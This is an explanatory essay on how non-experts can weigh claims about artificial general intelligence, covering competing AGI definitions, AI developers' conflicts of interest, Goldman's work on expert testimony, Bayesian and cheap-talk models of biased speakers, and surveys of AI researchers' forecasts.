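# Who can give an independent, credible assessment of artificial general intelligence

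## Why the people who know most about AGI are hard to rely on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, unlike a program that only plays chess or filters spam. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 in an article on automated weapons production, but almost nobody noticed. A few years later, Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, suggested the same phrase to a group of researchers looking for a book title, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). Only a small, unfashionable community used the term until business leaders took it over. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that it has since steered trillions of dollars in investment.

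Most of the work towards AGI now happens at a few developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models (a model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT). The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff know more than anyone else about what the newest models can do, but the developers have a lot to gain or lose from what the public believes about those models and how close AGI is.

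### Three questions and no agreed definition

A request for "an assessment of AGI" can mean at least three things. The first is whether AGI already exists, which requires comparing a model with a definition. The second is when AGI will arrive, which requires both a definition and a forecast of progress. The third is how fast AI is improving now, which can be measured without deciding what AGI is. Companies often mix these questions in their statements, using a figure about today's pace of work to support a predicted date for AGI.

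Events in September 2026 showed that asking whether AGI exists means little without a definition. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally announcing AGI, he answered, according to Huxiu, that the word no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become something closer to a spiritual concept. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Other OpenAI executives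 said the company was 80% of the way to AGI, or expected to reach it by the end of the year.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the company's mission in April but used the term without defining it. One of the most quoted forecasts, on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, is based on a very different definition. The forecast question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), sets four conditions that a single system must meet. One is a two-hour Turing test, in which a hostile questioner tries to tell the machine from a person. Another, preserved in a copy of the question at Longterm Wiki, is that the system must be able to assemble a model car robotically.

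Neither OpenAI's definition of AGI nor Metaculus's is simply the stricter one. A system that did every desk job better than the people now doing it, but could not do manual work, would have a fair claim to be AGI under OpenAI's charter, depending on how much of the economy's valuable work one takes to be physical. It would fail Metaculus's definition, which includes robotics, so the Metaculus date (September 2032, as of March 2026) is partly a forecast about robots. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers charity, observes that the four Metaculus conditions don't cover carrying through long projects or having new scientific insights, so a system could meet them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

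Other experts also disagree about whether AGI has arrived, though more about what counts as AGI than about what the models can do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports on a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra scored up to 99.9% on those games, but ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI because the games are closed and tidy, unlike the world. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, since language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.

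Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised a deeper objection to the charter's wording when she spoke to Information Age. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the threshold could move even if the machine stayed the same. She didn't think OpenAI's other formula, "generally smarter than humans", was any better, because it doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools. She thinks nobody can yet say that Astra is AGI, because there is no stable standard to measure it against. She seems right about whether AGI exists, but her objection matters less when the question is how fast AI is advancing, because a narrow measure can still be useful there if people interpret it narrowly.

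### What developers can see

Outsiders normally first get to use a model when it goes on sale, and by then its developers have been using its successor for some time. The same week that Brockman and Huang made their statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society noted that, by OpenAI's account, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. So anyone testing Astra that week, however carefully, was not testing OpenAI's best system.

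Developers also know what went into the training data, which affects what a high score means. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a model worked out the answers or had seen very similar questions in training. Developers also know their plans for compute, the computing power used to train and run models, and so roughly how large the next models will be. Some of this eventually becomes public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

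Another source of evidence is the experience of staff who work with the models all day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which draws on previously unpublished internal data, reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. No outsider could have produced this evidence about AI research acceleration, the degree to which AI speeds up the development of better AI, but it is weak as it stands. Shipping eight times as much code may not even double the rate of progress if research is limited mainly by choosing experiments or waiting for them to finish. Anthropic also chose which figure to release, and outsiders can neither check it nor see the figures the company did not release.

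People inside an AI company may not know how fast its development is moving. Anthropic amended its prospectus in November 2026 to add that it might soon reach the threshold its safety policy sets for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, reported that the company was speaking of future models and said current ones had not crossed the threshold. In the same passage, which Сизов (2026) reproduces in Ukrainian in *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ*, Anthropic admitted that it had in the past failed to detect significant accelerations in its own development until after they had happened. Each developer also has inside knowledge only of its own work.

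### Stakes in both directions

A conflict of interest is a stake that gives an assessor a reason to reach or publish one conclusion over another. For developers, the obvious stake is money. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) listed Anthropic as one of three American companies that might go public that year at valuations above $1 trillion, which no company had ever done on a US exchange. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, and its core business plan was "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI. The company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it could not do this. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI was buying huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue. Spending on this scale is hard to justify to anyone who expects AI to level off.

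Bold claims about AGI help a company attract researchers and political attention as well as money. A gifted researcher with several offers will tend to prefer the company that seems about to make history, and a chief executive who says he is about to change the world gets a hearing from presidents that a seller of office software does not. Suppliers such as Huang's company, which sells the chips, also benefit from these claims.

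AI companies also have good reasons to be modest about their models. A company that announces a machine able to outdo most workers, and perhaps to escape control, invites regulation and lawsuits and frightens the public. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus deal with threats to the business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights a fight with the Pentagon, possible nationalisation, and the chance that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. A company with these worries has an incentive to present its models as powerful enough to be worth buying, but not so unusual that governments need to intervene.

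Two experienced readers came away from that prospectus with opposite impressions. Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down the danger and trying to sound as much like a normal company as it could. Both may be right, because a prospectus has to attract investors and also protect the company from shareholders, who can sue if it leaves out a known risk. The sentence about nearing self-improvement can warn investors of a risk and also attract them to the company. Whether a developer's statement is exaggerated or understated, and by how much, depends on whom the company was addressing and what it wanted from them, so a reader can't correct every statement for hype by the same amount.

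### Bias, selection and error

Even without a conflict of interest, who joins or stays in a group can slant its opinions, which is called a selection effect. People who think AGI is near and enormously important are more likely to go and work on it. If a developer paid its staff nothing, forbade them to own shares and protected them completely from reprisal, they would probably still forecast AGI earlier, on average, than computer scientists at large. An employee who resigns and gives up a fortune no longer has the conflict but may well keep the outlook. Selection also affects groups with no tie to any developer. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus forecasters are unusually keen on AI, since that is presumably why they answer questions about it.

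Some experts are also simply wrong. In 2022, published AI researchers predicted that AI would not write simple Python code until around 2027, though they had nothing obvious to gain from that answer. AI could do it by 2024 at the latest, and perhaps in 2023. ARC Prize expected that AI would still need many more moves than a person to solve an unfamiliar game, even when it succeeded. Astra then used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize reported that its prediction had been wrong.

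Conflicts of interest, selection and error need different remedies. Disclosure helps with a conflict of interest, as does looking for statements that go against the speaker's advantage. Neither corrects for selection, which requires asking a wider group of people. The only remedy for error is to check old predictions against events. Developers' staff sincerely believed some of their mistaken forecasts, so treating them all as salesmanship overlooks errors that a change of incentives would not have prevented.

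People who are independent of the AI companies still have stakes of their own, though usually smaller ones. An academic may have a grant or a book whose argument depends on AGI being close, or on it being far away. A critic who has said for ten years that current methods cannot work would damage their reputation by conceding the point. Organisations that build tests have some reason to keep finding more to test. Campaigners against AI risk need the danger to be near enough to act on. 80,000 Hours has a similar interest, because it encourages people to take up careers dealing with the dangers of AI, and early dates for AGI make that case more pressing. These interests do not make outsiders equivalent to developers, since a research grant is far smaller than a trillion-dollar share sale.

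### Four tests for a source

Four properties determine how much readers can rely on a source about AGI, whether that source is a professor, a forecasting site, an inspector or a chief executive.

Access is what the assessor gets to see, which ranges from the public product to unreleased models, internal data and private conversations with staff. Competence is the ability to make sense of that material, and it varies with the question. Someone who can analyse how a model works internally may have no skill at predicting when things will happen, and a good forecaster may not know when a test result is an artefact of the set-up. Independence is the freedom both to reach an unwelcome conclusion and to publish it. A tester may have only the first, as when the company has the right to edit a candid report. A record that can be checked requires past statements definite enough to have been wrong.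 "We are in the AGI era" is too vague, whereas a forecast of when AI will pass Metaculus's model-car test is definite enough, even if the test seems an odd measure of intelligence.

The access an assessor needs tends to make them less independent. Developers own what an assessor most needs to see, and they mostly decide who can see it and on what terms. An outsider who wants access again has a reason to soften their criticism.

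### The case for listening to developers anyway

80,000 Hours looked for real experts to ask instead of the companies and concluded that there are none, only groups with different weaknesses. The table summarizes its comparison. Superforecasters are people who have proven accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic events, and Samotsvety is a team of especially successful ones.

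| Group and date of forecast | 25% chance of AGI by | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, January 2025 | 2026 | Best view of the next models; most nearly right about recent progress | Selection; reasons to hype; no forecasting expertise; too optimistic in the past; unclear definition |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | about 2032 | Understand the technology; less selection | No forecasting expertise; inconsistent answers, some already wrong |
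| Metaculus forecasters, January 2025 | 2027 | Skill at near-term forecasts; interest in AI | Probable selection for interest in AI; skill may not carry over to distant, novel events |
| Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | 2047 | Skill at near-term forecasts | Less knowledge of AI; some forecasts already wrong; answered before ChatGPT |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | about 2029 | Extremely good record; know more about AI | Stronger selection for thinking AI important; skill may not carry over |

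The dates are less comparable than the columns suggest because the groups were forecasting different things. The researchers estimated when AI could do all tasks better than people, the three groups of forecasters used the Metaculus conditions or very similar ones, and the company leaders had no clear definition. Some of the forecasts are also several years old. Metaculus had moved its 25% date to 2029 by February 2026.

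Even so, the comparison supports a serious argument for listening to the developers. They are the only group on the list that can see unreleased models, which make up most of what there is to know about the next year or two. Their forecasts of recent progress, though too optimistic, have also been among the most accurate. The superforecasters had less reason to exaggerate, but growth in computing power soon exceeded their predictions. 80,000 Hours concludes that progress will most likely be slower than company leaders expect, but perhaps by only a few years.

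The other groups have also moved towards the leaders, and every group in the review shortened its estimates in recent years. On Metaculus, the average wait for AGI fell from 50 years to five within four years. Between their 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers brought forward their median date for machines better than people at every task by 13 years. If the companies offered only hype, one would expect outsiders to have moved away from their estimates as evidence came in. The shift is weaker support for the companies if outsiders were partly following them, which is hard to rule out. The Metaculus dates also moved about two years later in the year to February 2026.

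The argument is strongest for claims about the near future that rest on a developer's own data, and it weakens as the claims become more distant or vaguer. In the table, for example, the leaders gave AGI a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2026, a year that is now almost over. Because they never settled what would count as AGI, Huxiu's three OpenAI executives could give three different answers in the same month about how far the company had got.

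## How a non-expert can weigh the word of an interested expert

When a company leader announces AGI and a professor denies it, a reader cannot examine the unreleased model but can examine the two speakers. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a layperson can ever have good reason to believe one expert over another without becoming an expert. The philosopher John Hardwig had called laypeople's reliance on experts blind. Goldman thought it need not be, and gave the example of someone sitting in a parked car with closed eyes, listening to a stranger describe the passing traffic. The listener may reasonably believe the descriptions. If the listener then looks up and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold, that reason is gone, although the listener has learned nothing new about the traffic. Similarly, a reader loses this reason to believe a commentator's claims about unreleased models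 on learning that the commentator has used only the public products.

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and can apply them to new questions. He separates a field's primary questions, such as when AGI will arrive, from secondary questions about the evidence and what leading researchers think of it. Someone who knows the evidence thoroughly but is largely wrong about the primary questions is an expert only in a weak sense. Nobody can yet show that they are an expert in the strong sense on when AGI will arrive, which fits 80,000 Hours' complaint that there are no real experts to ask.

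Some critics object to defining expertise by true beliefs. *What Do Experts Know* points out that a student who has taken one chemistry course knows far more chemistry than most people but is not a chemist. Goldman (2018) later proposed a definition based on what experts can do for laypeople with their special knowledge. This definition suits AGI better, since a researcher who can explain what a test result supports is useful even without predicting when AGI will arrive.

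### What a novice can find out

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have about two rival experts: the arguments each gives, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Arguments are of limited help to a non-expert, because only experts can check most of the premises. A non-expert can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman accepts this as a modest sign of the first side's greater expertise. He warns against reading much into quick and fluent answers, because coaching can produce them. That warning is relevant to chief executives, who get a lot of practice answering questions.

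Credentials are a form of agreement, since the people who award them certify that a candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A credential also covers only one field. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne recommends that experts be much more modest when they judge questions in fields where they lack the relevant evidence or skills. He notes that many questions belong to several fields at once. "When will AI do most jobs?" is clearly one of them. A machine-learning researcher who answers it is also making claims about wages, regulation and how fast firms adopt technology, while an economist is also making claims about what the next models will be able to do. Each deserves extra weight only on their own part of the question.

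Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's claims later, even if they couldn't have answered the question themselves. Few people could say now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone standing in the street there will know. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others don't. The answers need to be hard to guess, however, so a doctor who picks the right drug out of tens of thousands has shown more than a pundit who was right about a yes-or-no question.

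C. Thi Nguyen, another philosopher, is less hopeful. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), he contrasts fields where outsiders have an obvious test, such as whether the aeroplane flies, with fields where it takes expertise to recognise an expert. He calls the second kind cognitive islands, and his main examples are moral and aesthetic judgement. A novice who starts with poor judgement in such a field will choose poor advisers, learn from them, and then choose even worse ones.

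A novice can check only some claims about AGI. Anyone can see whether a program that AI wrote runs, and a forecast of a benchmark score (a result on a fixed set of tasks) can eventually be compared with the actual score. But there is no agreed outcome that would show a novice whether a model "really understands", or whether passing every existing test would amount to general intelligence. On these questions, people who already believe that AI is all hype, or that it is about to transform everything, can easily find advisers who will confirm their view.

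### When agreement adds nothing

It is tempting to count heads, especially when many prominent people say the same thing in the same month. Goldman used probability theory to show when counting is a mistake. Let H be the claim that AGI will arrive within five years, X the event that one expert believes H, and Y the event that another does. The strength of the first expert's opinion as evidence is the ratio

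P(X given H) / P(X given not-H),

that is, how much likelier the expert is to believe the claim if it is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means that the opinion is worthless as evidence. When both experts believe H, the combined ratio is the one above multiplied by

P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H).

Suppose the second expert is a disciple who believes whatever the first one does. If the first expert believes a claim, the disciple is certain to believe it too, whether it is true or false. The second ratio is therefore 1, and the disciple's agreement adds no evidence, however many other disciples also agree. Goldman's result also covers people who follow the first expert less often. If the second expert goes along with the first only 40% of the time, but is just as likely to do so when the claim is false as when it is true, the ratio is still 1. Goldman calls such a person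 a non-discriminating reflector.

A second expert's agreement adds weight when that expert would have had some chance of catching the first one's mistake. The second expert could have separate evidence, such as an independent experiment, or could have listened to the first's reasons, looked for objections the first had missed, and answered them. In the same week that OpenAI's president spoke of "the AGI era", Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote that AGI had arrived. His statement added weight only to the extent that he would have disagreed or kept quiet if OpenAI's claim had been wrong. If two engineers draw the same conclusion from the same internal presentation, the second engineer's opinion adds little to the first's.

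The philosopher John Pollock, commenting on Goldman's paper, suggested that people could treat experts as independent until they had some reason not to. Goldman replied that independence is a poor default because people in one field very commonly take their views from the same person or group. His reply seems right for AI, where a few companies and a small circle of prominent researchers supply much of what everyone else discusses. A small group of experts who reached their views separately can therefore outweigh a larger group who did not.

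### Putting a number on the discount

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, it is common sense to trust the other more. Goldman adds that interests can also distort sincere opinions. He cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may have mainly funded studies of drugs that already looked promising. Still, the gap suggests that a favourable report deserves less weight when the manufacturer paid for it, though it doesn't show how much less.

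A reader who has judged how honest a speaker is can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much to discount the speaker's claim. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a reader starts with a 20% estimate that AGI will come within five years. Asked whether it will, a company leader would have a 95% chance of saying "yes" if it is true and an 80% chance if it is false, because the company benefits from that answer. An insider who has seen the same models but has nothing to gain would have a 70% chance of saying "yes" if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false.

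In 1,000 such situations, AGI would be on its way in 200, and the leader would say "yes" in 190 of those. In the 800 where it is not on its way, the leader would say "yes" 640 times. The reader would therefore hear "yes" 830 times, and it would be true in 190 of them, or 23%. The table gives the results for both speakers and both answers.

| Speaker and answer | Probability of this answer if AGI is coming | Probability if it is not | Reader's estimate afterwards (20% before) |
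|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader says "yes" | 95% | 80% | 23% |
| Company leader says "no" | 5% | 20% | 6% |
| Disinterested insider says "yes" | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| Disinterested insider says "no" | 30% | 80% | 9% |

The leader's "yes" barely moves the estimate because the leader would probably have said "yes" even if the claim were false. This is so even though the leader is more likely than the insider to say "yes" when the claim is true. Eight leaders would have to say "yes" independently to raise the estimate more than the one insider does. If seven of them were following the eighth, the estimate would stay at 23%.

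The leader's "no", on the other hand, is stronger evidence than the insider's. Lawyers call such an admission a statement against interest, and it carries weight because the speaker had a reason not to make it. A reader therefore has to know which answer serves the speaker's interest. A leader who is asking a legislature to reject strict rules, for example, has a reason to call AGI distant. If that leader has a 60% chance of saying "no" when AGI is coming and a 70% chance when it isn't, a "no" lowers the reader's estimate that AGI is coming only from 20% to 18%.

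Anthropic's admission that it had failed to notice accelerations in its own research is embarrassing, and so more believable than its figure for how much code its engineers ship. But the admission appeared in a prospectus, where legal pressure to disclose risks made it less damaging than it would have been in an advertisement.

The result depends heavily on the probability that the leader would say "yes" falsely. If that is 50% instead of 80%, the leader's "yes" raises the estimate to 32%. If it is 95%, the estimate doesn't change. Reasonable people can disagree about this probability, and knowing that the leader has a conflict of interest isn't enough to determine it. Experiments on disclosing conflicts suggest that listeners often correct for them badly. It helps to choose the number before hearing the statement, because otherwise it is easy to discount only unwelcome news.

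A non-expert can discount an interested expert's word without assuming dishonesty. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) models auctions in which bidders each make an honest estimate of how much oil lies under a tract of land. The winner tends to be whoever overestimated most, so winning suggests that the estimate was too high. Companies that outspend everyone else on computing power for AGI are in a similar position. Their leaders may believe what they say and still be the people whose estimates of AGI's value happened to be highest.

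### Whether discounting for motive is a fallacy

One objection is that all this is ad hominem, because it attacks the speaker without answering the argument. Logic textbooks treat that as a fallacy, and a speaker's wealth does not weaken an argument for short timelines.

The objection is correct about arguments, but a bare statement that AGI is two years away is testimony. The listener's only reason to believe it is that the speaker does, so the speaker's knowledge and honesty are the evidence, and asking about them is no more a fallacy than asking whether a witness could see the road. Goldman makes a related distinction between accepting a conclusion because its premises are true and support it, and accepting it because the way the expert argues suggests that the expert knows the subject. Motive is relevant to how far to trust the expert, but not to whether the premises support the conclusion.

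Most statements combine testimony and argument. Anthropic's figure for how much code its engineers produce is testimony, and the company's interest in that figure is a fair reason for caution. The inference that more code means faster research is an argument, and it would be just as doubtful if a disinterested professor made it.

Even when a claim rests purely on argument, the speaker's motive is a reason to look for what was left out. An advocate can make a convincing case from true premises by omitting inconvenient facts, which a novice usually doesn't know. The novice should therefore find the other side's best reply and judge both. Motive alone is never evidence that a claim is false. In the calculation above, the leader's "yes" still raised the estimate slightly. Someone who concludes that AGI must be far off because a salesman says it is near makes the mistake the objection warns against.

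### What a biased speaker can still convey

The leader in the example had fixed habits, but a real leader knows that people discount what he says and can choose his words accordingly. Economists call statements "cheap talk" when they involve no expense or penalty for the speaker, don't commit him to anything and can't be checked. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information a speaker can still convey under these conditions.

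*Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching slides (Wolitzky, 2024), sets out the usual textbook version, which can be solved by hand. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and here it stands for how advanced a company's best unreleased model is. The company's leader knows the number and the public does not. The public wants its estimate to be as close to the truth as possible, while the leader wants the estimate to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount, called the bias. Suppose the bias is 0.1, so the leader wants to exaggerate only slightly, perhaps because investors who expected far too much would later sell.

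The leader would not keep reporting the exact truth to the public. If the public believed his figure, he would add 0.1 to it. If the public learned to subtract 0.1, he would add 0.2, and so on. Sobel and Crawford proved that in any stable arrangement, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone, the leader reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

With two ranges, the leader in effect says either "modest" or "advanced". Let t be the boundary between them. On hearing "modest", the public's best estimate is the middle of the lower range, t/2. On hearing "advanced", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + t)/2. A leader whose model lies exactly on the boundary must have no preference between the two words, because otherwise leaders just to one side of it would switch to the other word. He wants the public to believe t + 0.1, so that figure has to lie halfway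 between the two estimates:

t + 0.1 = t/2 + 1/4, which gives t = 0.3.

The two estimates are then 0.15 and 0.65, and the leader on the boundary, who would like 0.4, is equally far from both.

A third word would not work, because the same reasoning requires each range to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three ranges would have to be at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8 long, which adds up to more than the whole scale. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) states that, in general, three messages require a bias below 1/12 and two require a bias below 1/4. At 1/4, the lower range shrinks to nothing, so the leader's words convey no information. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such arrangements exist but confirmed the theorem.

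Even a single vague word can be useful. It cuts the public's average squared error by 63% at a bias of 0.1 and by 27% at 0.2. As in the Bayesian example, the statement that goes against the speaker's interest is more informative. At a bias of 0.1, "modest" places the model in the bottom 30% of the scale, while "advanced" leaves 70% of it open.

The leader also loses from this. Wolitzky notes that in this version of the model, both sides prefer arrangements that convey more information. The public allows for the leader's bias, so on average he misleads nobody, and when he has remarkable news he cannot convey it. A developer with a real advance therefore has a selfish reason to let outsiders check it.

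The model overstates developers' credibility in some ways. It assumes that the public knows the speaker's bias, which is hard when a company talks up its models to investors and plays them down to regulators. It also assumes that what the leader wants the public to do depends on the truth. Wolitzky points out that cheap talk conveys nothing if the speaker wants the listener to say yes whatever the facts are, as some fundraisers do. In other ways the model understates developers' credibility, because it leaves out reputation and the law. A chief executive who will be raising money again next year, or who signs a prospectus, has something to lose by making a false statement.

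*Cheap Talk* (Krishna and Morgan, 2018) lists three ways to get more out of a biased expert: longer exchanges, contracts with the expert, and asking additional experts. In theory, two experts who both know the truth will tell it if the listener can respond to any disagreement in a way that both would hate. Rival AI companies don't meet these conditions, because neither knows what the other's unreleased models can do. Two people inside one company might meet them, if a listener could question them separately.

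Biased speakers can also be informative about matters on which they have no stake. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who cares only about making a sale. The seller can credibly tell the buyer which good is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. A developer that wants to sound impressive might likewise be believable when it says its models are further along in programming than in biology. Wolitzky questions how robust this is, because even a slight preference for selling one good could decide what the seller says. A developer about to launch a product for biologists would have such a preference.

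### What silence conveys

Some facts about AI can be checked, such as a released model's score on a public test. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* analyses this case with a salesman who may hide any evidence about his product but may not falsify it. Milgrom concludes that the buyer should assume the worst about anything the salesman hides, and that the salesman will therefore reveal everything. Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument in 1980, as Milgrom acknowledges.

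Suppose each of many developers has a checkable score between 0 and 100, all equally likely, and wants to look as capable as possible. If the public assumed that a silent developer had the average score of 50, every developer above 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing. Milgrom gives a shorter proof. A salesman who can always show everything will never give a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the full evidence would, so the buyer's opinion is never too low. Since a rational buyer is right on average, that opinion can never be too high either.

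Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to look at only a few pieces of evidence. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the weakest of these. The same assumption is useful for reading the charts in a product launch. If a company ran 40 tests and published its best five, the other 35 results were no better than the weakest of those five.

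The argument depends on the buyer being able to tell that the salesman is hiding something. Milgrom says this amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Often nobody can verify it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines speakers who may or may not know the facts, and uses the testimony of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general, as an example. Listeners had to judge both what had happened and whether he really didn't know about it. Under that kind of doubt, the reasoning that forces everyone to disclose no longer holds.

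A small change to the example shows by how much. Suppose one in four developers has an innocent reason for not publishing, unrelated to its score. Developers without such a reason will now hide any score below 33, because they can pass for the innocent ones. Half of all silent developers are then innocent, with an average score of 50, and the other half are hiding scores that average about 17. The public's best estimate for a silent developer is therefore 33. Silence still lowers the estimate from 50, but it no longer implies the lowest possible score.

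AI developers have many innocent reasons for not publishing a test result. They may not have run the test, or publishing the result could help a rival or teach an attacker something, which is also the usual reason for redacting an evaluator's report. Because such reasons are often genuine, a company with something to hide can credibly give them too. The bad news it might be hiding depends on the test. Silence about programming skill suggests a weak model, but a dangerously strong one if the test was whether the model could help make a weapon.

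Readers can infer the most from a company's silence when the fact withheld is narrow and harmless to reveal. They learn almost nothing when a company declines to publish its training methods, but rather more when it won't say whether it has a model well ahead of the one it sells, because a yes or no would give away few secrets. If a developer promised to publish a particular result by a particular date, it cannot easily claim later that it never ran the test or that the result was always too sensitive to release. When that date passes without a result, readers are close to the position of Milgrom's buyer and can reasonably assume that the result was bad.

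## Surveys of AI researchers and the academics' own ties to industry

Surveying everyone who does AI research is one way to get around the developers' silence and their stake in the answer. Thousands of people publish papers on AI each year, and many have never worked on AGI or for a company that wants to build it. 80,000 Hours suggests this wider group as a way to reduce selection bias. The group includes people who study medical images or robot arms, as well as people who joined a developer because they expected AGI soon. Some selection bias remains, because people who think AI is a dead end rarely make a career of it.

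Staff at an AI company can have very different expectations of AI from the general public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Selection probably explains only part of the gap, because Anthropic's staff also know the newest models, own a stake in the company and do work that suits AI unusually well. Published researchers are a better comparison group than the general public because they share much of the staff's technical training but mostly work elsewhere.

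### Whom AI Impacts asks

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, has led the best-known survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Most of the important research in AI appears at conferences rather than in journals, so her team invites recent conference authors. The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. For 2023 the team added four more publication venues and wrote to everyone whose address it could find, about 20,000 people.

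Under this rule, nobody at AI Impacts decides who counts as an expert, which is an advantage over a hand-picked panel. But company researchers publish at the same conferences as academics, so the sample includes some of the people whose conflicts of interest a reader may have hoped to avoid.

In 2023, 15% of those invited took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote to answer critics of the survey, argues that this is normal or better for a survey of its kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted only about 10% for invitation lists as long as hers. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%. The rate matters less than whether the 15% think differently from the other 85%. To attract people without strong views, the team offered $50, sent many reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

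The team also looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate, and people who took their first degree in Asia at 84% of it. The latter group expects human-level AI sooner, so a representative sample might have given slightly earlier dates. Grace accepts that researchers who work on AI's dangers are probably keener to reply, and AI Impacts has links to that community. But only about 10% of respondents called the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest, so such researchers can't make up much of the sample. Some doubt remains because the team couldn't look up what non-respondents think about AGI.

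### The dates the researchers gave

Grace's team asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. This standard is stricter than AGI defined as matching people at most cognitive work, because it includes physical work such as surgery and house wiring and requires the machines to be cheaper. Someone could therefore, without contradiction, expect AGI in 2035 and high-level machine intelligence much later.

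In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues combine the survey answers into a single date. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three pairs to get a probability for every year, then averages the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

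Such a date can hide sharp disagreement. If three researchers put the chance of success by 2047 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50%, although only one of them gave that answer. The real answers ranged from the next few years to centuries away. The average had a narrower margin of error in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this comes from the larger sample and doesn't mean that researchers were converging.

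The table gives the results of the first three waves. The last column is for a second question, about when machines could do every occupation.

| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

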